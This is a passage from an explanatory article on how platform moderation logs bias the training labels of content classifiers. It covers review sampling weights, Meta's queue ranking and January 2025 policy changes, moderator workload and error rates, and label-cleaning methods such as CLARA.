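If the platform knows how likely each post was to be reviewed, the engineer can weight each reviewed post by one divided by that chance. In the 1% audit, each post counts as 100, so eight violations stand for 800. Posts that reached reviewers through the normal queue get much smaller weights. With these weights, the reviewed posts represent the whole platform.

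For this to work, every post needs some chance of review, a condition that De-Arteaga and colleagues say rarely holds for selective labels. A fixed lower threshold violates it because a low-scoring post that nobody reports has no chance of review. To fix this, the platform would have to send a few such posts to reviewers at random. The chance of review also must not depend on any unrecorded factor that helps predict whether a post breaks the rules.

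The calculation takes little compute, but the platform must record each post's chance of review when it decides whether to review the post, because later versions of the classifier will give different scores. The results are also less stable. A reviewer who wrongly finds a violation in a post with a weight of 100 adds 100 violations to the estimate. Engineers can cap the largest weights to reduce this effect, but then posts that rarely get reviewed count for too little again.

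### Storing approvals

Storing approvals is the easiest remedy, since reviewers already make these decisions and some tools don't record them. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes a system in which reviewers originally marked only violations. If they left part of a video unmarked, that part might have been fine, or they might not have watched it. Adding a reject button gave the developers clear negative labels.

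The platform has to keep the text with each decision and pay to store it, even if the writer might later want it deleted. Reddit's moderation log keeps entries for only 90 days, according to Samory, so a subreddit that wants a longer record has to make its own copy. Samory estimates that a classifier trained on approvals wrongly flags half as many acceptable comments as one trained only on never-reviewed comments.

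Posts that moderators approved can't replace ordinary posts in the training data, though. Samory's classifier, trained on removed and approved comments, classed only 59% of never-reviewed comments as acceptable, and most of the rest were presumably harmless too. An engineer needs both kinds, but should give approved posts much more weight in a classifier that helps reviewers sort their queue than in one that scans everything on a platform, because most posts in the queue have already looked suspicious to somebody.

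## How enforcement priorities shape what the classifier learns

A platform's enforcement log can change even when its users' behaviour does not. If the company looks harder for one kind of violation or rewrites a rule, the mix of posts its moderators remove changes. The log therefore reflects the company's choices as well as its users' behaviour, and a classifier trained on it will learn the mix of cases in the log as if it were the mix of violations on the platform.

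### Three reasons for a rise in removals

Facebook removed 25.2 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2021 and 31.5 million in the second, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021). Users may have posted more hate speech, or Facebook may have searched harder for it or changed its definition.

The number of removals can't settle this, but Meta also publishes prevalence figures. Its version of prevalence counts views instead of posts. People label a sample of content for violations, and Meta estimates what share of all views went to violating content it had missed. Comparing the two figures helps:

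| What changed | Removals | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Users post more violations | Up | Up |
| The platform searches harder | Up | Down |
| The rule becomes stricter | Up | Up, under the new rule |

The prevalence of hate speech fell slightly in the second quarter of 2021, from 0.05–0.06% of views to 0.05%, so harder searching most likely explains the rise in removals. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that software found only 23.6% of the hate speech the company removed when it first published this figure, and over 97% by October 2021. Better tools can increase removals without any change in staff. In March 2026, Meta reported that AI systems in one of its tests caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did.

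The rise in enforcement against fake accounts, by contrast, fits a real increase in those accounts. Facebook acted against 692 million of them in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, and Meta (2026) estimates that their share of daily users also rose, from about 4% to 5%.

A stricter rule also raises both figures, so distinguishing it from a rise in violations requires a record of when the rules changed. In late 2020, Meta clarified its rule on certain nude images and restored some posts it had already removed. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that this changed the restored-post count Meta had published for the previous quarter.

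### How Meta ranks the queue

A platform can also search harder for one kind of violation by moving it up the review queue. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how Meta ranked posts for its reviewers, who handled over two million items a day. It estimated an "integrity value" for each post:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

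Severity is a number that Meta gives to each type of violation, with 0 for a post that breaks no rule. The constant keeps a serious post from sinking to the bottom just because few people will see it. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Post | Predicted views | Predicted severity | Value with no constant | Value with a constant of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a popular thread | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
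| Terrorist recruitment in a small group | 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Ben's comment about the canal | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,010 |

When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the post whose value is changing fastest. A post that will get 50,000 views in the next hour therefore comes before one that will get the same number over a month.

The published formula has no term for legal deadlines. If a national law gave the platform a day to answer a complaint, the platform would need a separate queue for such cases or a rule that raised their priority as the deadline approached. Reviewers would then see more posts from that country than the formula alone would send them.

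Nobody knows a post's severity before someone reviews it, so the system has to predict it. Meta's teams have built many risk models for this, ranging from classifiers trained on reviewers' past decisions to simple searches for certain phrases. Their scores aren't comparable, because a 0.7 from the nudity model may point to a worse post than a 0.9 from the hate-speech model. Meta had first dealt with this by giving each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time, and later by using a single model for every type. The 2022 system instead rescales each model's scores using recent reviews. It divides the scores into ranges and estimates a multiplier for each range:

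β = Σ *xy* / Σ *x*²

Here *x* is the score a model gave to a reviewed post, and *y* is the severity the reviewer found. If posts that the nudity model scored at 0.7 had an average severity of 3, then β is about 4.3, and the next post with that score gets a predicted severity of 0.7 × 4.3, or about 3. If posts that the hate-speech model scored at 0.9 had an average severity of 2, the next post with that score gets a predicted severity of 2. When several models score the same post, the system uses the highest prediction.

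The system can calculate these multipliers only from reviewed posts. To give new or rarely checked models a chance, it adds a margin to each multiplier, and the margin shrinks as reviews accumulate. Such methods are called bandits, after slot machines, because a gambler must similarly choose between a machine that has paid well and one he has hardly tried. Lykouris and Weng cite Meta's algorithm as an example of the short-sighted methods they criticise.

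The multipliers update every five minutes, so priorities can shift quickly. After the European football championship final in 2021, users posted racist emojis at black footballers. Meta wrote a risk model that looked for those emojis in discussions of football, and the calibration could then use reviews to estimate how reliable the model was. A log from that week would show a jump in racist abuse, partly because there was more of it and partly because Meta had a new way to find it.

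In a twelve-day test in August 2021, the new ranking increased the total integrity value of the reviewed posts by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%) with the same reviewer capacity. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old ranking would have needed about 780,000 extra hours of review a year to match it. But integrity value includes Meta's own severity numbers, so the gain means reviewers saw more of what Meta cared about most. That is a sensible aim for a review queue, but it may well make the log a less representative sample of violations.

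### Moving the search from harassment to terrorism

Suppose a platform gets a million posts every month, of which 10,000 are harassment and 1,000 support terrorism. In January its reviewers remove 60% of the harassment and 30% of the terrorism content. The company then moves most of its search effort to terrorism, and in June the reviewers remove 20% of the harassment and 90% of the terrorism content.

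| | Actual violations, either month | Removed in January | Removed in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Terrorism | 1,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Total | 11,000 | 6,300 | 2,900 |
| Share of all posts | 1.1% | 0.63% | 0.29% |
| Terrorism as a share of the total | 9% | 5% | 31% |

Someone who looked only at removals would conclude that violations fell by more than half and support for terrorism tripled, although users did the same things in both months.

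The classifier's scores change as well. Suppose that 80% of posts with one kind of wording are harassment, and 80% of posts with another kind support terrorism. If the engineer labels everything that stayed up as acceptable, and reviewers are equally likely to catch any violation of the same type, the scores come out like this:

| Wording | Correct score | Trained on January | Trained on June |
|---|---|---|---|
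| Typical of harassment | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Typical of terrorism | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the January classifier flags the harassment and misses the terrorism, and the June classifier does the reverse.

Leaving never-reviewed posts out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the June classifier still has only a third as many examples of harassment. Terrorism also makes up almost a third of the violations in its training data instead of a twentieth, so mistakes on terrorism content count for more in the average loss. Training a separate classifier for each rule would stop the terrorism examples from affecting training on the other rules, but the harassment scores would still fall by two-thirds if missed violations were labeled acceptable.

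### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced changes to both its rules and how it searches for violations. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the change to the search. Meta's filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal content and serious violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything.

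Meta also dropped several restrictions on speech about immigration and gender, according to the free-speech group FIRE. 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy* reports that the new rules let users call gay people "mentally ill" and immigrants "trash". GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports that a Meta document examined by an Australian royal commission lists "immigrants are criminals" as a permitted statement.

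Removals then fell sharply. Facebook removed about 5.8 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024. It removed 3.4 million in the next quarter, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Information Age's *Meta TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission* reports that by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was 1.2 million, a drop of 79%, and Instagram's had fallen from 7.4 million to 2 million. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, accepted the 79% figure in evidence to the commission but said he didn't know whether the move to relying on reports explained the whole drop.

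Mistakes fell too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10–20% of removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding action against large spam campaigns. The company switched off some inaccurate filters, raised thresholds and required more than one review before some removals. It says this halved mistakes in the United States within a quarter. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

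The digital-rights group SMEX objects that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. This is fair, because if removals fall by half and the error rate stays the same, mistakes also fall by half. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, isn't affected in this way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Removals seem to have become more accurate, though the December 2024 estimate may not be comparable because it excludes some spam.

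Good told the commission that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed low. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that this shouldn't be possible after a 79% drop in removals, unless users would never have seen the removed posts or the measure is faulty. Meta counts removals by post and prevalence by view, so removals could fall this much without raising prevalence if most of those posts had few viewers, which may well be the case. The rule change could also explain it. A looser rule lowers prevalence because fewer posts count as violations, while a weaker search for violations raises it. If the new rule halves the views that would count as violating, and the share Meta fails to prevent doubles, prevalence stays the same. Fewer mistaken removals could explain only a small part of the drop in removals, unless Meta had been much less accurate on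 hate speech than on other content.

Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content in 2024 to better training for these labelers. The figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of that year. Meta has given several explanations for changes in this figure. For example, its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a fall at the end of 2025 to changes in detection.

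| Quarter | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Published explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Higher again | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
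| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

An engineer at Meta could separate these causes better than an outsider, but would still need a fixed set of posts that people had labelled under both the old and new procedures. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports, which changes the procedure again.

Relying on reports makes the labels depend on who complains and how reviewers respond. In early 2026, researchers from the ADL, an American Jewish civil-rights organisation, reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram, which removed 7% of it, according to Israel National News. The ADL used its own judgement to choose the posts, so Instagram's rules may have allowed many of them. If reviewers looked at the other 93% and left them up, the log now records each of those posts as acceptable.

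### Why the policy version matters

A reviewer applying Meta's old rules would remove a post that calls immigrants trash, and a reviewer applying the new ones would leave it up. Each label is correct under the rules that reviewer applied. If an engineer pools equal numbers of them, the classifier learns to score such posts at about 0.5, which is wrong under either version. The training data need to record which version of the policy each reviewer applied.

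To interpret a post's label, the engineer needs to know how posts were reaching reviewers at the time and which thresholds the filters used, as well as the policy version. In December 2024 a filter might have found an insult that broke both the old and the new rules, but in February 2025 the same insult would probably have stayed up unless somebody reported it. The user's age can matter too, because Meta continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for reports.

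With this information, an engineer can keep old labels for rules that haven't changed and have reviewers judge the other posts again. Throwing out all the old data would be wasteful, since four-fifths of Xiaohongshu's labels were still valid after it changed its rule.

Avadhanula and colleagues use a simpler method, which reduces a post's weight with every hour since it arrived. This suits gradual changes in what users post but works less well when a rule changes on a particular day. Just after the change, obsolete labels still have almost full weight. Later, the system discounts labels about terrorism that are still valid as fast as obsolete ones about immigration.

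Sanctions can stay in place after a platform drops the rules behind them. In December 2025, Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure that it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer existed. An engineer who labels posts by the current status of the accounts that posted them could therefore be applying rules that Meta had dropped.

Scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, can be misleading when nobody knows which version produced them. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, after Jigsaw had retrained the classifier. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark also changed, although the models had generated no new text.

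### Languages and regions

Local law can account for a large share of a platform's records. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted 84.6 million items on Facebook and Instagram for breaking local laws but not its own rules. More than 84 million of these were gambling content in Indonesia, where the law required Meta to block it automatically. The worldwide total had been 148 million in the previous six months. By the second half of 2025 it had fallen to about 27 million, mainly because Meta blocked less in Indonesia. If an engineer counted every restriction as a violation, gambling posts in Indonesia would far outnumber many other kinds of violation, and the classifier might penalise talk of gambling everywhere.

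Meta's evidence about its own systems is uneven too. Avadhanula and colleagues ran their test in separate markets, most defined by language, including Turkish, Hindi, Thai and Burmese. They dropped Dari, Pashto and Urdu partway through because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan that month, so the 13% gain doesn't cover those three languages. In 2025, Meta reported the drop in mistakes for the United States before it published a global figure.

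A global average can hide a serious problem in a smaller language. Suppose 2% of Meta's removals were in one language, and only half of those were correct. If 92% of its other removals were correct, overall precision would still be about 91%.

Uneven searching also affects a classifier that covers several languages. Suppose two languages each have 100,000 posts, including 1,000 threats, but the platform finds 800 threats in one and only 200 in the other. If the remaining posts are labelled acceptable, threats appear to make up 0.8% of posts in the first language and 0.2% in the second. A classifier that can recognise the language will tend to score the same threat lower in the second. Users of that language would then get less protection from the classifier because the platform had searched their posts less thoroughly.

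### When a developer would want the same priorities

Moderators can legitimately set priorities. A recruitment video for a terrorist group can do far more harm than a rude comment, and a company with limited reviewers should look for the video first. Searching less aggressively for minor violations can also reduce mistakes. The digital-rights group EFF was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes automated flagging caused, including the removal of LGBTQ+ content. The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* reports that Good made a similar argument before the royal commission, although he accepted that Meta has the tools to detect antisemitic content at scale.

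Enforcement priorities can also be political, and reasonable companies disagree about them. EFF objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, particularly for anti-LGBTQ+ speech. TikTok told the same royal commission that it prefers to "err on the side of caution", and that in one quarter it had made 98% of its Australian removals before anyone reported the content. Anyone who trains a classifier on either company's log adopts that company's priorities.

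A developer building a tool to sort Meta's review queue would want the tool to reflect Meta's priorities, but it is still better to keep those priorities out of the labels. Meta's formula multiplies predicted severity by predicted views. A developer can go further by estimating the probability of each type of violation and multiplying it by a separate severity number. If the company later decides that harassment deserves more attention, it changes the severity number for harassment. In the example of harassment and terrorism, the priorities were in the labels, so the company would have to review missed posts and retrain the classifier.

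A developer building an output classifier for a chatbot might also want to treat help for terrorists as worse than an insult. But a platform may neglect insults because few people will see them, or because it has too few reviewers, and neither reason applies to software that can score every reply. The June log doesn't record these reasons separately, so a developer who trains on it can't adopt the judgement about harm without the other reasons.

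## How reviewers' workload affects the labels

When there are too few reviewers, fewer posts get a human decision, and those decisions come later. Reviewers are also pushed to decide quickly, which can make their decisions, and therefore the labels, wrong. An engineer can often spot missing or late decisions in the log, which records when each decision was made. Wrong decisions are harder to detect because they look the same as right ones.

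### A little more work, a much longer wait

Facebook's researchers built *QUEST* to test changes to the review system without imposing them on real reviewers. When a user reports a post or a classifier flags it, the system creates a job, which waits in a queue until a reviewer with the right language and training is free. A review can take from a few seconds to many minutes.

In one example, reviewers in Texas have 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work, and the average job takes 189 seconds from entering the queue to a decision. Facebook considers sending them another queue, which would increase the work by only 3%, to 1,653 hours. The average time would rise to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long, because the reviewers' spare time would fall from 59 hours to seven and they could hardly ever catch up after a busy spell.

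A late label can't be used for training until it arrives. Ben's comment about the canal waited two days for a reviewer, and in that time the classifier scored similar comments the same way as before.

When reviewers are scarce and always take jobs from the highest-ranked queue, they may never reach the lower ones, so some kinds of post may get no labels. *QUEST* describes an alternative that draws a set percentage of jobs from each queue, so that every queue gets some labels even in a busy week. For reports that need a fast answer, the researchers also simulated a priority score that rises as a job waits. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines, but the most urgent cases took longer.

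### Choosing what to review

Lykouris and Weng model the choice of which posts to review. In each period, say an hour, a post may arrive. The software can observe only the post's type, meaning the features a classifier extracts from it. It immediately keeps or removes the post and decides whether to add it to the review queue. At the end of the hour, the software picks one post from the queue, and the more reviewers are on shift, the more likely they are to finish reviewing it in that hour. The reviewer then corrects the software's decision if it was wrong, and the label joins the training data.

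Every post has a cost for each hour it stays up, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The software should keep a type of post if its average cost is negative. With the usual fixed thresholds, only posts whose average is close to zero go to review. An invented example shows how this can waste reviewers' time:

| | Grumbling about referees | Playful-sounding threats |
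|---|---|---|
| Cost of each post | Always −0.1 | −2 for 80% of posts, +5 for 20% |
| Average cost | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Average hourly loss from keeping them all | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average hourly loss from removing them all | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Loss that a review could avoid | 0 | 1.0 |

With thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, reviewers would read all the grumbling, even though they would never change a decision about it. They would read none of the threats, a fifth of which are real. The average would be a good guide to what needs review only if losses varied equally within every type.

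Fixed thresholds also do not change with the reviewers' workload. A moderator in Portugal, quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, described evening shifts with more content and fewer moderators than morning shifts. The same thresholds can therefore overload one shift and leave another with time to check posts that the software has misclassified.

Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the loss a review could avoid with the delay it would cause. If people would keep viewing a threat for ten hours, a review could avoid a loss of 10. The rule estimates delay by counting how many posts of the same type are already waiting. If loss and delay have equal weight, a new threat joins the queue only if fewer than ten other threats are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

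Lykouris and Weng prove that relying only on software or only on reviewers can produce an average excess loss that grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under their rule, the guaranteed limit on this loss grows with the square root of that time, so the limit doubles if posts stay in view four times as long.

This rule works if the software has accurate estimates of the average losses. Otherwise, it may make the wrong choice for a whole type of post. Say that posts with a new meme are mostly harmless, so that keeping them loses 0.2 an hour and removing them loses 3. The rule uses only the smaller loss, on the assumption that the software keeps them, so few of these posts join the queue. Reviewers busy with longer lines may never get to them, and if the software is actually removing them all, no label will correct it. Lykouris and Weng add a priority queue for especially useful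 labels to prevent this. A separate labelling team could do the same, but they argue that it would waste capacity because it couldn't adapt to changes in the number of posts.

In the model, reviewers always judge a post's harm correctly. Making them work twice as fast therefore has no drawback, because the queue gets shorter and the labels stay just as good. If real reviewers keep misjudging some type of post, each new label increases the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer.

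Choosing posts so that moderators' time is used efficiently may raise the error rate in their labels. Kivlichan, Liu and Lin (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, found that moderators and software together performed better when moderators reviewed the comments the model was least certain about instead of the most toxic ones. Those uncertain comments are probably hard for people too. Facebook researchers Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, observe that human mistakes often correlate with the difficulty of the task, which the classifier's score can reflect.

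### Seconds per post

Moderators describe having very little time for each item. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, which allows 19 seconds each without a break. Another moderator, quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, reported 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take less than three and a half hours, so these figures must leave out waiting or other work, or be rough guesses.

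The Indian moderators often chose whatever took the least time. Chatterjee watched through screen-sharing as they dealt with quick cases first and left complicated ones waiting, so the hard cases, which are the most useful for training a classifier, may be labelled last. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, and moderators were more likely to remove it. A removal label may therefore reflect the design of the menu rather than how bad the moderator thought the post was.

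UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. A Tunisian moderator said daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and moderators had to play videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Many moderators said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. Some turned off a tool that blurs disturbing images because they couldn't label blurred images precisely enough to meet their targets. At one company, a team leader gave all the sexually explicit content to a single worker. A classifier trained on that worker's decisions would learn one person's interpretation of the rules on sexual content.

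The federation is campaigning for better conditions, and its interviews don't measure how often moderators make mistakes. The companies also dispute parts of its account. Gill's *Big Tech Moderators Unite to Fight Trauma* reports that Telus, a contractor, says it already meets the campaign's demands, and that Meta says it audits contractors to check that they provide the required on-site support. Neither reply gives the number of seconds a moderator has for each post.

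### What a 95% target permits

Companies also expect moderators to be accurate at least 95% of the time, according to Glasswings' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet* (2025). A moderator can meet that target and still wrongly remove many posts when most of the queue is harmless.

If 100 of 1,000 queued posts break the rules, a reviewer who catches 90% of the violations and wrongly removes 5% of the other 900 posts makes 90 correct removals and 45 wrong ones. A third of the 135 removals are wrong, although the reviewer's overall accuracy is 94.5%, just short of the target.

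| Violations among 1,000 posts | Violations caught | Harmless posts removed | Total removals | Share of removals that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 135 | 33% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 67 | 73% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | No removals | 90% |

In the second row, the reviewer wrongly removes twice as many harmless posts, and half of the removals are wrong. In the third, lower prevalence reduces the reviewer's precision, just as it would a classifier's. The last row shows a reviewer who approves everything without looking and still scores 90%.

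Approvals are much more reliable than removals. In the first row, only ten of the 865 approved posts, about 1%, break the rules. An engineer with money for some extra checking should spend most of it on the removals.

How much this label noise harms a classifier depends on where the mistakes fall. If they fall at random, a post that has a true chance *p* of breaking the rules gets a removal label with probability

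0.05 + 0.85*p*

A classifier trained on enough of these labels would score obviously harmless posts at about 0.05 and clear violations at 0.90, which ranks the posts correctly even though the scores are slightly off.

Hurried reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be random, though. Suppose that 60 of the 900 harmless posts are joking threats between friends, like Ben's, and that all 45 wrong removals come from these 60. The reviewer's accuracy is still 94.5%. But the classifier now learns to score joking threats at about 0.75, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag every one.

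### Fatigue and repeated exposure

Nguyen and colleagues name fatigue and pressure as common causes of simple mistakes, but give no error rate for either. Some moderators describe a more lasting effect. One in Türkiye told UNI Global Union that, after enough exposure, watching someone cut their own arms provoked no more reaction than watching someone eat. We can't tell from the interview whether a numbed reviewer would underrate how serious a post is or still apply a clear rule correctly.

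A related problem is the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a claim because they have seen it before. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested 199 moderators at TaskUs, a moderation contractor, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated 16 headlines about COVID-19 for interest. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was about the same for true and false headlines.

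In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, when they first saw them. This removed the effect for false headlines. A moderator who checks a post against a misinformation rule may therefore have some protection, while one who checks the same post for nudity probably has less.

Lin and colleagues warn that repeated exposure could lower the quality of training data. But the effect after one earlier viewing is small, and the moderators were rating headlines, not deciding whether to remove them. The effect also matters mainly for rules about false claims, so it wouldn't explain a mistake about Ben's joke.

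### When violations become rare

Reviewers may also change their standard without noticing, though the evidence for this comes from laboratory volunteers. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers told students to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift went the other way.

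Another of the experiments was closer to moderation. Volunteers read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether to allow each one. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, the volunteers rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

When a platform improves its filters, the software removes the worst abuse before anyone reviews it. Reviewers then see fewer serious violations and may start to remove milder posts. The written rule would stay the same, so the policy version stored with each label wouldn't show the change.

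But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Airport security staff looking for weapons and radiologists looking for cancer tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether feedback explains the difference in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Medical professionals and untrained volunteers tried to identify blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. When the share of blast cells fell from half to a fifth, participants who were told after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to call a cell a blast cell, though the effect was smaller among professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no change.

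Moderators rarely learn right away whether a decision was correct, so Levari and colleagues' result fits moderation more closely. But experienced moderators may know roughly how rare violations are, and earlier studies that Lyu and colleagues review found that such knowledge can make people miss more targets even without feedback. So it's hard to predict whether a moderator would become stricter or more lenient.

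The order of the work may also matter. The untrained volunteers who started with feedback stayed reluctant in the next block of images, where they got no feedback and half the cells were blast cells again. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports persistent effects of this kind in an online study of skin lesions. A moderator who moves from one queue to another might likewise keep applying the standard that suited the first. A platform could check for both problems by slipping the same old posts into its queues every month and seeing whether the decisions change.

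### Agreeing with the software

Many posts reach a reviewer with a flag from a classifier or a highlighted phrase, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. According to the University of Queensland, the Indian moderators were more likely to rely on tools to remove flagged words or phrases because this was quicker than making their own assessment. This evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it shows that the practice exists but doesn't measure how many wrong labels it causes.

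If reviewers accepted even a moderate share of flags without checking them, the classifier would look better than it is. For example, if a classifier flags 200 posts and 100 of them break the rules, its precision is 50%. If reviewers accept 40% of the flags without checking and judge the rest correctly, they remove all 100 violations and 40 harmless posts, so the classifier's precision calculated from the log is 70%. The next version is then trained on those 40 harmless posts as violations, which reinforces its predecessor's errors and adds to the feedback loop created by how posts are chosen for review.

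The platform can estimate how much the software's flag affects reviewers' decisions by hiding it from a random half of them and comparing how often each half removes the same kinds of post. Until it has done so, an engineer shouldn't treat a reviewer's agreement with the software as an independent second opinion.

### Asking another reviewer

The usual remedy for mistakes is to have several people review the same post, but this takes time, as *CLARA* (2020) points out. In the example with 100 violations among 1,000 posts, the platform could have three people review everything and follow the majority. If their mistakes are independent, only about 6% of the removals will be wrong, but the work triples. It is much cheaper to recheck only the removals, with a third reviewer to settle any disagreement:

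| Procedure | Reviews needed | Correct removals | Wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for each post | 1,000 | 90 | 45 |
| Three reviewers for each post, majority decides | 3,000 | 97 | 7 |
| Recheck removals, third reviewer breaks ties | About 1,187 | 89 | 4 |

Rechecking removals adds 19% to the work and corrects nine-tenths of the wrong removals, but it can't catch the ten violations that the first reviewer approved.

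CLARA, which Facebook used in its review system, applies the same idea more flexibly. It estimates how likely each post is to break the rules, given who reviewed it and what they decided, and sends the post for another review only if the estimate isn't certain enough. The estimate requires the prevalence of violations and a "confusion matrix" for each reviewer, a table of how often that person gives each answer for posts in each true category.

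Before anyone looks at a post, the odds that it breaks the rules are 1 to 9. The same reviewers as before remove 90% of violations and 5% of harmless posts, so a removal is 18 times as likely if the post is a violation. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If a second reviewer also removes the post, the odds become 36 to 1, or 97%. If the second reviewer approves it, the probability falls to about 17%. If the first reviewer approves the post instead, the chance that it breaks the rules is only 1%. With a required certainty of 95%, CLARA could therefore accept a first approval but would need a second review after a removal.

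Facebook doesn't know the posts' true labels or any reviewer's confusion matrix in advance. CLARA estimates both, together with the prevalence, from posts that several people reviewed. If someone often removes posts that everyone else approves, CLARA estimates a high rate of wrong removals for that person and gives their removals less weight. It can also include a classifier's score as if it came from another reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in use at Facebook, CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

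An engineer could use CLARA's probability as a soft label, training on 0.67 instead of 1 after a single removal. This label would mean that the post probably breaks the rule but the reviewer may have made a mistake, whereas the soft labels in the Wikipedia data measure how divided people are.

None of these methods can correct a mistake that most reviewers share. If each reviewer has a 75% chance of removing any one of the 60 joking threats, one reviewer would remove about 45 and a majority vote of three would remove about 51, so voting makes the labels worse. CLARA would probably also assign these posts a high probability of breaking the rules, because it estimates reviewers' accuracy largely from whether they agree. Only someone with more time or more information, such as Ben's explanation in his appeal, could correct these labels.

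Reviewers' reliability can also differ between easy and hard posts, which a single confusion matrix for each person does not capture. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, modelled reliability as varying with the classifier's score. On public datasets, this improved predictions of the true labels by 1–4% on a measure that combines precision and recall. *Venire* identifies hard cases by predicting which comments moderators would disagree about, so that a panel can decide them. To train its model, the researchers gave each comment to only one person, as in a typical moderation log.

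Rechecking removals takes up reviewers' time. The reviewers in Texas had less than 4% of their time to spare, so they couldn't take on 19% more reviews unless the platform sent them fewer posts. With time for 1,187 reviews, they could review 1,187 different posts once each, making about 107 correct removals and 53 wrong ones, or they could review 1,000 posts and recheck the removals, which would leave 89 correct removals and four wrong ones. A manager who has to remove as much abuse as possible might choose to have each post reviewed once, but an engineer who wants training labels would usually be better off with the rechecked removals.

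## What appeal outcomes reveal about the labels

Rechecking removals takes reviewers' time, but platforms already recheck the removals that authors appeal. An engineer could change the label from 1 to 0 for every post restored on appeal and trust the other labels. This would work if platforms restored only posts they had removed by mistake, and if every author whose post was wrongly removed appealed.

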